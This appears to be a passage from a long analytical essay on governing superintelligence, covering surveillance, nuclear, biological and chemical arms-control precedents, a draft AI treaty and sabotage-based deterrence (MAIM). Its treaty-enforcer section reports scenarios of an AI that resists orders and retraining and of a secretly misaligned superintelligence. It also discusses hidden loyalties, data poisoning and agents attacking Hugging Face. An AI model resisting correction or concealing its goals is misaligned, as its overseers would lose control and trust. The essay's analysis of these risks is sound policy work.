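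Finally, whoever controls the list of rules could misuse the system. Cryptography can guarantee that the system reports only violations, but a government could add "organizing a protest" to the list, and the system would enforce that rule too. Requiring several parties to approve each change would help only as long as they stayed independent. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) warns that surveillance AI already strengthens authoritarian power, while mainstream machine learning researchers give limited attention to technical safeguards such as privacy protection.

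### Do enough people want mass destruction?

Critics of the hypothesis point out that people have long been able to do far more damage than they do. Many terrorists have political goals that the end of the world would not serve, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. Groups that do want the world to end are small and often incompetent.

This is a good reason to doubt the figure of one in a million. But if the true figure were one in 100 million, there would still be about 80 such people, and with the worst technologies one is enough to cause a catastrophe. The lack of past catastrophes is also weak evidence, because until now an attacker has needed rare skills as well as the wish to kill, and superintelligent advice would supply the skills.

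It is harder to settle whether such a technology exists. Nielsen suggests comparing Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without new policing or governance. Nielsen thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume something like this without having argued for it.

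Nielsen illustrates how the assumption could fail with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so anyone who learned enough chemistry could set the deserts alight with a spark and a little oxygen. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly. The example shows that a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it, but it doesn't show how likely our own is to be vulnerable.

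### Could resilience be enough?

Buterin proposes making targets harder to hurt instead of watching everyone. Cheap vaccines and clean air might limit the damage from a technology that would otherwise destroy civilization. Some critics go further and want faster progress in every field, so that countermeasures arrive sooner.

Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable, and he recommends work on outbreak monitoring and air filters. By definition, a black ball is a technology that such measures fail to stop in time. Resilience could therefore make black balls much rarer without refuting his argument about what one would require. The case for faster progress in everything is weaker, because an antidote has to be delivered as well as invented.

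Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* suggests that researchers map which technologies lead to which others and mark the dangerous branches, so that people can avoid them. He compares this to a good mechanic, who can repair a car without knowing every part because he has a mental map of how the parts work together. Superintelligence might make such a map feasible. But an accurate map would also guide anyone who wanted to develop a black ball, so the mapmakers would have to keep part of it secret. Bostrom's story of the physics students suggests that this secrecy might fail.

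### Could surveillance create extremists?

Ćirković also argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of it. For example, in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade. Surveillance that drifted toward totalitarianism could produce more people who want to destroy civilization, and governments would respond with more surveillance.

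Oppression plausibly creates extremists, but Ćirković's example comes from a novel, and he does not estimate how many it creates. Democracies also produce extremists. In the novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire radicalized by an ecological ideology, and in reality, Aum Shinrikyo arose in Japan.

How much the effect matters depends on how well the surveillance works. Suppose 8,000 people would attack and the system stops 99% of them, leaving 80. If it also doubles the number of would-be attackers, 160 get through, still far fewer than 8,000. But if it doubles their number and stops only 30%, 11,200 get through. Surveillance that is intrusive enough to enrage people but easy to evade could be worse than none, and a real system might be in that state for years before it became reliable.

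Surveillance also affects people who never plan any harm. The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that new and unpopular ideas need privacy to develop. A system that reported only violations would reduce this problem, provided people believed it reported nothing else. Anyone who controlled the system could also use it to seize power and keep it.

### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom claims that the hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance and global governance, that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, and that other considerations may outweigh it. Some critics attack him for a stronger claim he doesn't make, that even a slight chance of a black ball obliges the world to monitor everyone. Ćirković also thinks that some critics have misunderstood Bostrom, and he presents his own proposals as additions to Bostrom's rather than criticisms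 of them. He points out that the totalitarian potential of Bostrom's measures grows in proportion to the size of the threat.

The misreading is partly Bostrom's fault. His paper opens with a list of policy implications, one of which is that civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Readers can easily miss the condition, which is that civilization would need this to have a general capacity to handle one type of black ball. He also says almost nothing about how to prevent abuse beyond the idea of divided permission. He explains that the dangers are already well known, but a reader deciding whether the system should be built needs that part of the argument.

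Bostrom would begin with much narrower measures. He suggests tracking key biotechnology equipment, checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, protecting whistleblowers, and having a few closely monitored suppliers make DNA instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to everyone. Rules for these laboratories and suppliers can be fairly precise, and inspectors can check the hardware regularly, so Omohundro's tools would work much better there than in the daily lives of eight billion people. The narrow measures fail against a black ball that anyone could make in a kitchen, the case that led Bostrom to the panopticon.

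## Nuclear, biological and chemical arms control as precedents

Bostrom considers a treaty with intrusive inspections as one form of global governance. Governments have been negotiating such treaties since 1946, for weapons ranging from nuclear bombs, which need huge factories, to biological agents, which fit in a vial. The results give some idea of which parts of AI a treaty's inspectors could control.

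### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, set out the terms in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could run small reactors and some power stations under license. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to lead the world in atomic knowledge to recognize misuse.

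International ownership would also have made inspection simpler. If countries may enrich uranium, inspectors have to work out what each plant is for. Under Baruch's plan, a country would have broken the rules just by having an enrichment plant, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains.

The order of steps was harder to agree on. The plan began with a survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have quit after learning the Soviet secrets from the survey. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and would have to reveal both first. Five days after Baruch's speech,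 the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, with all countries first banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones within three months. This would have disarmed only the United States.

The two governments also disagreed about punishment. Baruch wanted it to be "immediate, swift, and sure", with no great power able to veto it. Critics such as Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, replied that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight, whatever the voting rules were.

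A fairer sequence would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent inspections in November 1946. But it also quotes Gromyko saying 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Many American officials felt little urgency because they thought Soviet industry was too backward to catch up soon. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

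Zaidi and Dafoe describe a more basic obstacle, which they call the transparency-security tradeoff. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have revealed so much about the Soviet Union that Stalin would have seen them as a threat to its survival. AI inspections could have the same problem, since an inspector who sees enough of a data center to know what it is training may also learn how to copy the model or sabotage the building.

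### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, did not ban existing nuclear weapons. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate toward disarmament.

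Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that treaty members without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Much of this work consists of measuring the uranium and plutonium at each site and comparing the amounts with the operator's records. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. That amount is easy to hide, but the reactor and reprocessing plant needed to produce it are harder to hide. The required inspections do not cover the five nuclear-weapon states, and *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, a reference article, notes that the treaty has no means of verifying their progress toward disarmament.

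In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Five had tested them by 1968. Nine countries have them now, with about 12,187 warheads in total, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining. Herd fears the spread of AI, but nuclear weapons have spread very slowly. The treaty was only partly responsible, because American protection also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build their own.

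North Korea's departure exposed a weakness in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets members withdraw on three months' notice. In January 2003 North Korea claimed it had already served nearly all of that period years earlier. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) records that the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council a month later, because the agency could no longer verify what was happening to the country's nuclear material. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

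Force can also damage inspection. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, saying they wanted to prevent a bomb. SIPRI (2026) concludes that the attacks undermined that goal by ending the IAEA's continuous monitoring in Iran. Countries without nuclear weapons also complain that the five have not kept their promise to disarm. In May 2026 a third consecutive conference to review the treaty ended without an agreed document.

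A similar bargain for AI would require most countries to do without superintelligence while a few kept it. The countries without it would probably want a large share of the benefits and a way to check that the few did not use their AI against them. Countries might also gain more by cheating than they would with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more warheads add little once a country has a second-strike capability, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

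### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, which had helped negotiate it, secretly expanded its own program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization, and the program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

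In 1979 a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not grasp the size of the Soviet biological weapons program until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, 17 years after the ban on biological weapons took effect.

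Inspectors might not have uncovered it much sooner. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and staff can sterilize a tank before a visit and start again later from a single vial. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defensive laboratories. The convention now has 190 members, and SIPRI reports that talks on strengthening it deadlocked again at the end of 2025.

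A copied AI model is more like a vial of a pathogen than a nuclear weapon. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters fits on a one-terabyte drive smaller than a phone. Anyone who has one copy can make more, and the drive looks the same whether its owner plans to cure diseases or attack a power grid.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, which the biological convention lacks. Members declare their chemical weapons stocks and factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors watch members destroy the stocks, and also visit ordinary chemical plants that could make weapons or their ingredients. A member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection of any site at short notice. The host may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation, which eases the tradeoff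 between transparency and security.

Eight countries declared about 72,000 metric tons of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States destroyed the last of these in 2023. No other treaty has eliminated such a large declared arsenal of weapons of mass destruction under international inspection. Destroying the stocks took 26 years because the work was dangerous and expensive, but inspectors could verify it by counting shells and weighing chemicals.

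Inspectors found it much harder to show that no country had kept weapons back. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemical agents, and by 2016 its program seemed to be gone. OPCW investigators later established that Syria had broken the convention's rules and had used chemical weapons several times since 2014.

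Proof did not lead to effective punishment. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the international investigation that was assigning blame for the attacks. OPCW members then voted to let their own organization name the attackers, but Syria still did not comply. The breakthrough came only after the government fell, when its successor promised in 2025 to help dismantle what remained. SIPRI also reports allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan, and that the OPCW confirmed the presence of a riot control agent at battlefield sites in Ukraine. (The convention allows police to use such agents but bans them in war.)

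### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defensive weapons. Each country could have two sites for shooting down long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 amendment reduced this to one site each.

Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and one side also has a defense that can stop 90. If the other side fires all its warheads first, 910 get through, so the defense is nearly useless. But if the side with the defense strikes first and destroys 90% of the other's warheads, only 100 remain to retaliate, and the defense stops all but ten. A modest defense is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first. This gives the other side reason to build more missiles or, in a crisis, to fire before it loses them, which is a clear case of the security dilemma.

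The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty relied on satellites instead of visiting inspectors, and neither side was allowed to interfere with the other's satellites. Missile defense then needed enormous radars that took years to build. In 1983 American satellites spotted one near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and tore the radar down. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, cites the arms talks that produced this treaty as evidence that even bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. The talks do show this, but each side could check the other's compliance without needing its permission.

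The United States left the treaty in June 2002, saying it needed protection from small attacks by countries such as North Korea. Russia abandoned another arms treaty, START II, the next day. No rapid arms race followed, and both countries kept reducing their deployed warheads for years. But Russia developed weapons to get around missile defenses, and President Vladimir Putin presented them in 2018 as an answer to the American withdrawal. One of these, the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile, reportedly flew more than 14,000 kilometers in a 2025 test.

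By 2026, little remained of the agreements that had limited the US and Russian nuclear arsenals. New START, the last treaty capping the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February. The United States is planning Golden Dome, a national missile defense that would include interceptors in space. SIPRI gives an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion.

Superintelligence might make a missile shield work, and a rival could then fear losing its second-strike capability even if the builder wanted only protection. A new treaty limiting defenses would also be harder to verify than the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because satellites can detect a building-sized radar but not a software update that makes existing interceptors ten times more accurate.

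### What inspectors need to find

Verification has worked best for weapons that required scarce materials or large facilities and that only a few actors could build. Some parts of AI fit this description much better than others.

| Activity | Scarce materials | Visible facilities | Few actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Reactors and enrichment plants | Yes |
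| Building missile defenses in 1972 | No single material | Very large radars and launch sites | Two |
| Keeping a large chemical arsenal | Some ingredients | Factories and storage sites | Eight declared one |
| Making biological weapons | Hardly any | Often look like ordinary laboratories | Fewer than could do it with AI's help |
| Training the most capable AI | Advanced chips | Large data centers | A few companies |
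| Running a copied AI model | Far fewer chips | Possibly one room | Potentially thousands |
| Improving algorithms | Some chips for experiments | None of its own | Thousands of researchers, and soon AI |

Training large models is the most promising target for arms control, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and a big data center uses as much electricity as a city. But chips have many more legitimate uses than enriched uranium does. Zaidi and Dafoe add that businesses all over the world already depend on AI, while nuclear technology had little economic importance when diplomats first tried to control it.

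Governments would also have less time to respond to the theft of a model than to the seizure of a nuclear plant. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might need a year to make a bomb, perhaps less if it had prepared in secret. A thief can copy a finished model in hours, so it may be too late to prevent anything by the time inspectors notice.

### The 2025 draft agreement

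The most detailed attempt to apply these lessons is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe, possibly for decades.

The agreement's limits depend on how many computing operations developers use to train a model. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Outside monitored sites, nobody could gather more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Together, those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

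To enforce this, governments would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring inside them. Members could sanction violators and eventually use more forceful ways of disrupting a project.

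If an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. The cap would weaken over time, even if it looks reasonable at first, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. After four years at that rate, the same 16 chips could do in nine days what would once have taken them two years.

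For this reason the agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. The proposal argues that this ban is verifiable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The Soviet biological weapons program is a discouraging precedent, because it employed a similar number of people and its true size stayed secret for well over a decade. If AI could do the research itself, there would be even fewer people to interview.

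The drafters also say that the world has to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once one exists, a treaty would have to control who runs AI as well as who trains it, which they expect to be more invasive. If superintelligence already exists, aligned or not, that point has passed. The agreement allows unmonitored clusters of up to sixteen H100s, which have 1.28 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold a trillion-parameter model, so such a cluster could run a stolen one. A single slow copy might not be very dangerous, but a treaty made after superintelligence exists would need a much lower cap or chips that block unapproved models.

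The drafters acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. Britain's proposal is closer to that first stage. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to secure during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

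These principles set no limit on training and no penalties, so the compact would not stop a government that wanted to cheat. Prompt reporting could still be useful, given how long Australia waited to hear about the Medicare breach. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

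### An AI that enforces a treaty

Superintelligence might make verification easier as well as harder. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the scenario that Buterin criticized, the United States and China each have a superintelligence, and the two systems negotiate a peace treaty and jointly design a third AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Consensus-1 upholds the treaty even if someone later orders it not to or tries to retrain it. Both countries then gradually switch to new chips that run only treaty-compliant AI.

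An AI inspector would address several problems that defeated earlier agreements. It could examine everything on a rival's computers and report only violations, so neither government would have to show its secrets to the other. It could understand the technology as well as anybody it inspected, as Baruch wanted his Authority to do. It could also stop a forbidden project within seconds, without a vote that anyone could veto.

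But somebody has to check that the enforcer upholds the treaty. In the scenario, neither government can check this alone. The Chinese superintelligence is secretly misaligned and bargains for its own benefit, and the Americans learn this only because their own AI is honest with them.

Solving alignment would not fully solve this problem, because each government would still need evidence that the other side's engineers had not built in something extra, such as a hidden loyalty that could stay dormant for years. Today's methods are far from providing that evidence. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a November letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

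The two governments could agree on all the code and training data in advance, train the enforcer separately in each country, and compare the results. If they made the process exactly repeatable, matching results would show that neither side had swapped in a different model. The agreed data could still be harmful, since attackers can hide a flaw in a few hundred documents. Each side could have its own AI search for such traps, but the side with the better AI would be better at both hiding and finding them, so the method works best between countries with similarly capable AI. Other countries with good enough AI could add their own checks.

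The governments would also have to decide whether anyone could switch the enforcer off. If either could do so alone, it could cheat after switching the enforcer off, but if nobody could, any mistake in the treaty would become permanent. Baruch's plan called for constant review because he expected the line between dangerous and harmless activities to move as science advanced. An enforcer could allow changes that both governments approve, but one government's AI might then trick or pressure the other's leaders into approving a change.

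A more limited enforcer could raise alarms and leave the response to people. Its errors would be easier to correct, because each government could investigate an accusation before acting on it. The drawback is that governments may receive proof of a violation and still fail to stop it, as happened in Syria. But a faulty enforcer with control over every chip could disarm one side before anyone had time to investigate.

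## Deterrence by sabotage between AI powers

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty can still deter each other with threats. One proposal is for them to threaten to sabotage any project that might give one country superintelligence before the others.

The threat would cover well-aligned AI too, because a system that faithfully serves its owner can still frighten everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. An AI's good values would reassure Russia only if Russians could check them. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, starts from a similar premise, that if the United States alone had superintelligence, Chinese leaders would expect either the Communist Party to fall or China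 to stop being a great power.

### Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison

In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays. It argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

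Aschenbrenner expected billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a two-year lead equals 20 years of progress at the old pace, about the technology gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. A three-month lead, roughly what the best public proprietary model has over China's best open-weight model, equals only two and a half years. AI would have to speed up military research 80-fold for that lead to equal 20 years. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of even a few months might be decisive if AI improved itself very quickly.

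Several later writers have questioned how easily research becomes usable weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, James Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (*AI and International Security*, 2026) that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. Rendall and colleagues report a further doubt, that spies might steal any advantage before its owner could use it. Aschenbrenner also worried about theft and wanted American laboratories locked down to prevent it.

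Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could defeat those as well, which is the most disputed part of the argument.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) draw a different conclusion from the same fear. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a superpower would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

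The greatest worry in "Superintelligence Strategy" is "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI, with no humans involved. This could turn a small lead into a huge one within months. It could also produce a system that nobody controls, which would threaten the developer's allies as much as its enemies.

A worried state could respond in increasingly drastic ways:

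1. It spies on the project.
2. It secretly sabotages the project, for instance by having hackers or insiders degrade the training so that the model turns out worse than expected.
3. It openly attacks the data center's cooling or power supply through computer networks.
4. It bombs the data center.
5. It threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or starts a wider conflict.

Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary, because AI projects are easy to disrupt in other ways. Frontier models need huge data centers, which give off too much heat to be hidden easily underground, and many laboratories have poor security.

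The standoff would be safer if states explained in advance which activities would provoke which responses, and built data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. They should also let rivals see enough to tell recursive AI self-improvement from ordinary commercial AI, and avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that they appear to be preparing a bid for dominance.

Two other policies accompany MAIM. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, protecting model parameters from theft and building safeguards into AI products. Competitiveness means bringing AI and drones into the armed forces and making more chips at home, so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off the supply.

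Nonproliferation is hard to combine with MAIM, because a laboratory has to be secure enough to keep out a terrorist group but vulnerable enough for a superpower's saboteurs to get in. The stronger security Aschenbrenner wanted would reduce theft, but it would also make a rival's threat of sabotage less credible.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening a state with something much worse than giving up its plans. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that MAIM does this. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue.

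Whether they are right depends on what else the sabotage destroys. Suppose a government values sole possession of superintelligence at 100 and its ordinary AI industry at 40, and expects sabotage to stop a bid for superintelligence 80% of the time. If the sabotage would also ruin the ordinary industry, a bid is worth 20 on average, so the government is better off keeping its 40. If the sabotage would leave the ordinary industry alone, a bid is worth 52, so the government should go ahead. Narrow, covert attacks, which are the least likely to start a war, are therefore also the least likely to deter a bid.

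Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps going. The state would have to divert money from research to protection. It might choose slower methods than a recursion if those provoked less sabotage. If it ignored every warning, other governments would at least know what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would continue at all costs once it expected this response.

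Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence because retaliation would be less reliable and a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on prevention, so a developer that fears losing a project has reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. This is a good answer on whether sabotage can stop a project, but a state that cannot identify the saboteur may blame the wrong country and attack it.

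### Red lines and hidden progress

A threat works better if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the red line. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if necessary.

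They also argue that red lines can be vague. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how bad the attack would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat. But everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas AI takes over research gradually, one task after another. Rendall and colleagues think the central role of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of this process. A government could honestly say that humans were still in charge even if those humans did little more than approve the AI's suggestions.

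Outsiders would find this hard to check. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* and warns that a sudden jump in ability could take rivals by surprise. In a paper for OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues add that a rival might find it essentially impossible to see discoveries made inside a small data center. In July 2026, OpenAI took 12 days to find out that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know much less about a company's systems than the company does.

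False alarms could be as dangerous as missed recursions. If a rival has 20 large AI projects, and an intelligence service has a 5% chance each year of mistaking each one for a recursion, the service will raise about one false alarm a year. Rehman and colleagues worry that such mistakes could lead to attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but blame the race to superintelligence, since frightened states would spy and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They propose verification, including chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centers, and expect the threat of sabotage to push states toward accepting it. It might, but governments that allow inspections also show potential saboteurs where to strike. The same tradeoff between transparency and security helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

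### Dispersed and well-defended projects

Sabotage also has to do enough damage. Suppose a developer has spread its chips evenly over ten sites, keeps backup copies of its half-trained model, and needs another six months to finish training. Bombing five of the sites would mean committing five acts of war to delay the model by about six months, and the developer could use that time to disperse its remaining chips further.

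Cyberattacks are less provocative, but they may stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if AI projects become hard to hack, MAIM will depend only on the threat of missile strikes and become unstable. The earlier evidence on software suggests that AI could eventually make important systems much harder to break into. The leading project would have the best AI for securing its systems, so it might become hard to hack at about the same time as it became dangerous.

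Hendrycks and Khoja respond that protecting a project against every kind of attack would take a lot of time and effort, which would make the developer less competitive. That is probably true for now, while the most capable models need enormous data centers, but it becomes less true as better algorithms reduce the computing power developers need.

### Escalation

Pruet and colleagues describe how a state that is permanently behind in AI might choose between waiting and attacking. If AI improves gradually, waiting does the weaker state little harm, and attacking would do it more harm than good. If a small lead can suddenly become decisive, attacking may look like the less harmful choice. In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a government could attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to make a breakthrough.

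Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They think clear warnings and graduated responses can make this less likely.

The strongest argument for MAIM is that the temptation to sabotage exists with or without a doctrine. But a doctrine can make sabotage more common by making it respectable. MAIM's proponents compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. That precedent is discouraging, because the 2025 strikes ended continuous international monitoring there. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas China and the United States have them.

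Secret attacks carry a further risk. Rendall and colleagues note that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its forces, so both sides could expect to win. Fearon suggests that mutual hacking could also encourage caution if commanders suspect that their systems will fail, because they would then have less reason to begin a complicated operation.

### Three ways to stop nuclear retaliation

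If nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence, a country that falls behind has much less to fear and less reason to sabotage anyone. That depends mainly on whether the country would keep its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack. For example, Fearon considers North Korea quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons, even though it has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy. Fearon also says crises between nuclear states are more like auctions than wrestling matches, because a weaker side that cares more about the outcome can keep raising the risk of nuclear war.

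An attacker could try to destroy the other side's weapons before they launch. Submarines and truck-mounted launchers survive mainly by being hard to find, and AI could help find them. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. That would produce a century's worth of new sensing technology by 2040, before the last of the 12 planned American Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. One possible method uses superconductors, which can detect the slight magnetic disturbance from a metal hull. They would be easier to use at sea if they worked at higher temperatures. AI shows some promise in the search for such materials, but no one has confirmed a breakthrough.

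Fearon replies that an attacker has to find and destroy everything at almost the same moment, with equipment it can never test under real conditions. Suppose the defender has 100 hidden weapons, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 37%. Even if the chance for each weapon is 99.9%, the attacker has about a 10% chance of losing at least one city. The defender can also add decoys. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining data from all the necessary sensors may be too hard for any computer. Fearon also reports a suggestion that countries could move their submarines into lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai if they could no longer hide them in the oceans.

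The independence assumption makes the defender look safer. A single new way of detecting submarines might reveal all of them at once, making the chance of destroying the whole fleet much higher than calculated. A defender is safer with several kinds of weapons that do not share a weakness.

An attacker could also disable the command systems that order retaliation. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers it possible that superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" able to do this. Fearon would protect these systems by isolating them further from other networks and combining strong encryption with random code tables on paper. (If operators use each code only once and keep the tables secret, advances in breaking encryption like those of December 2026 would not help an attacker.) The disruption would also be temporary, so the attacker would still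 have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon admits having no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers themselves, but notes that such an AI would cause much bigger problems.

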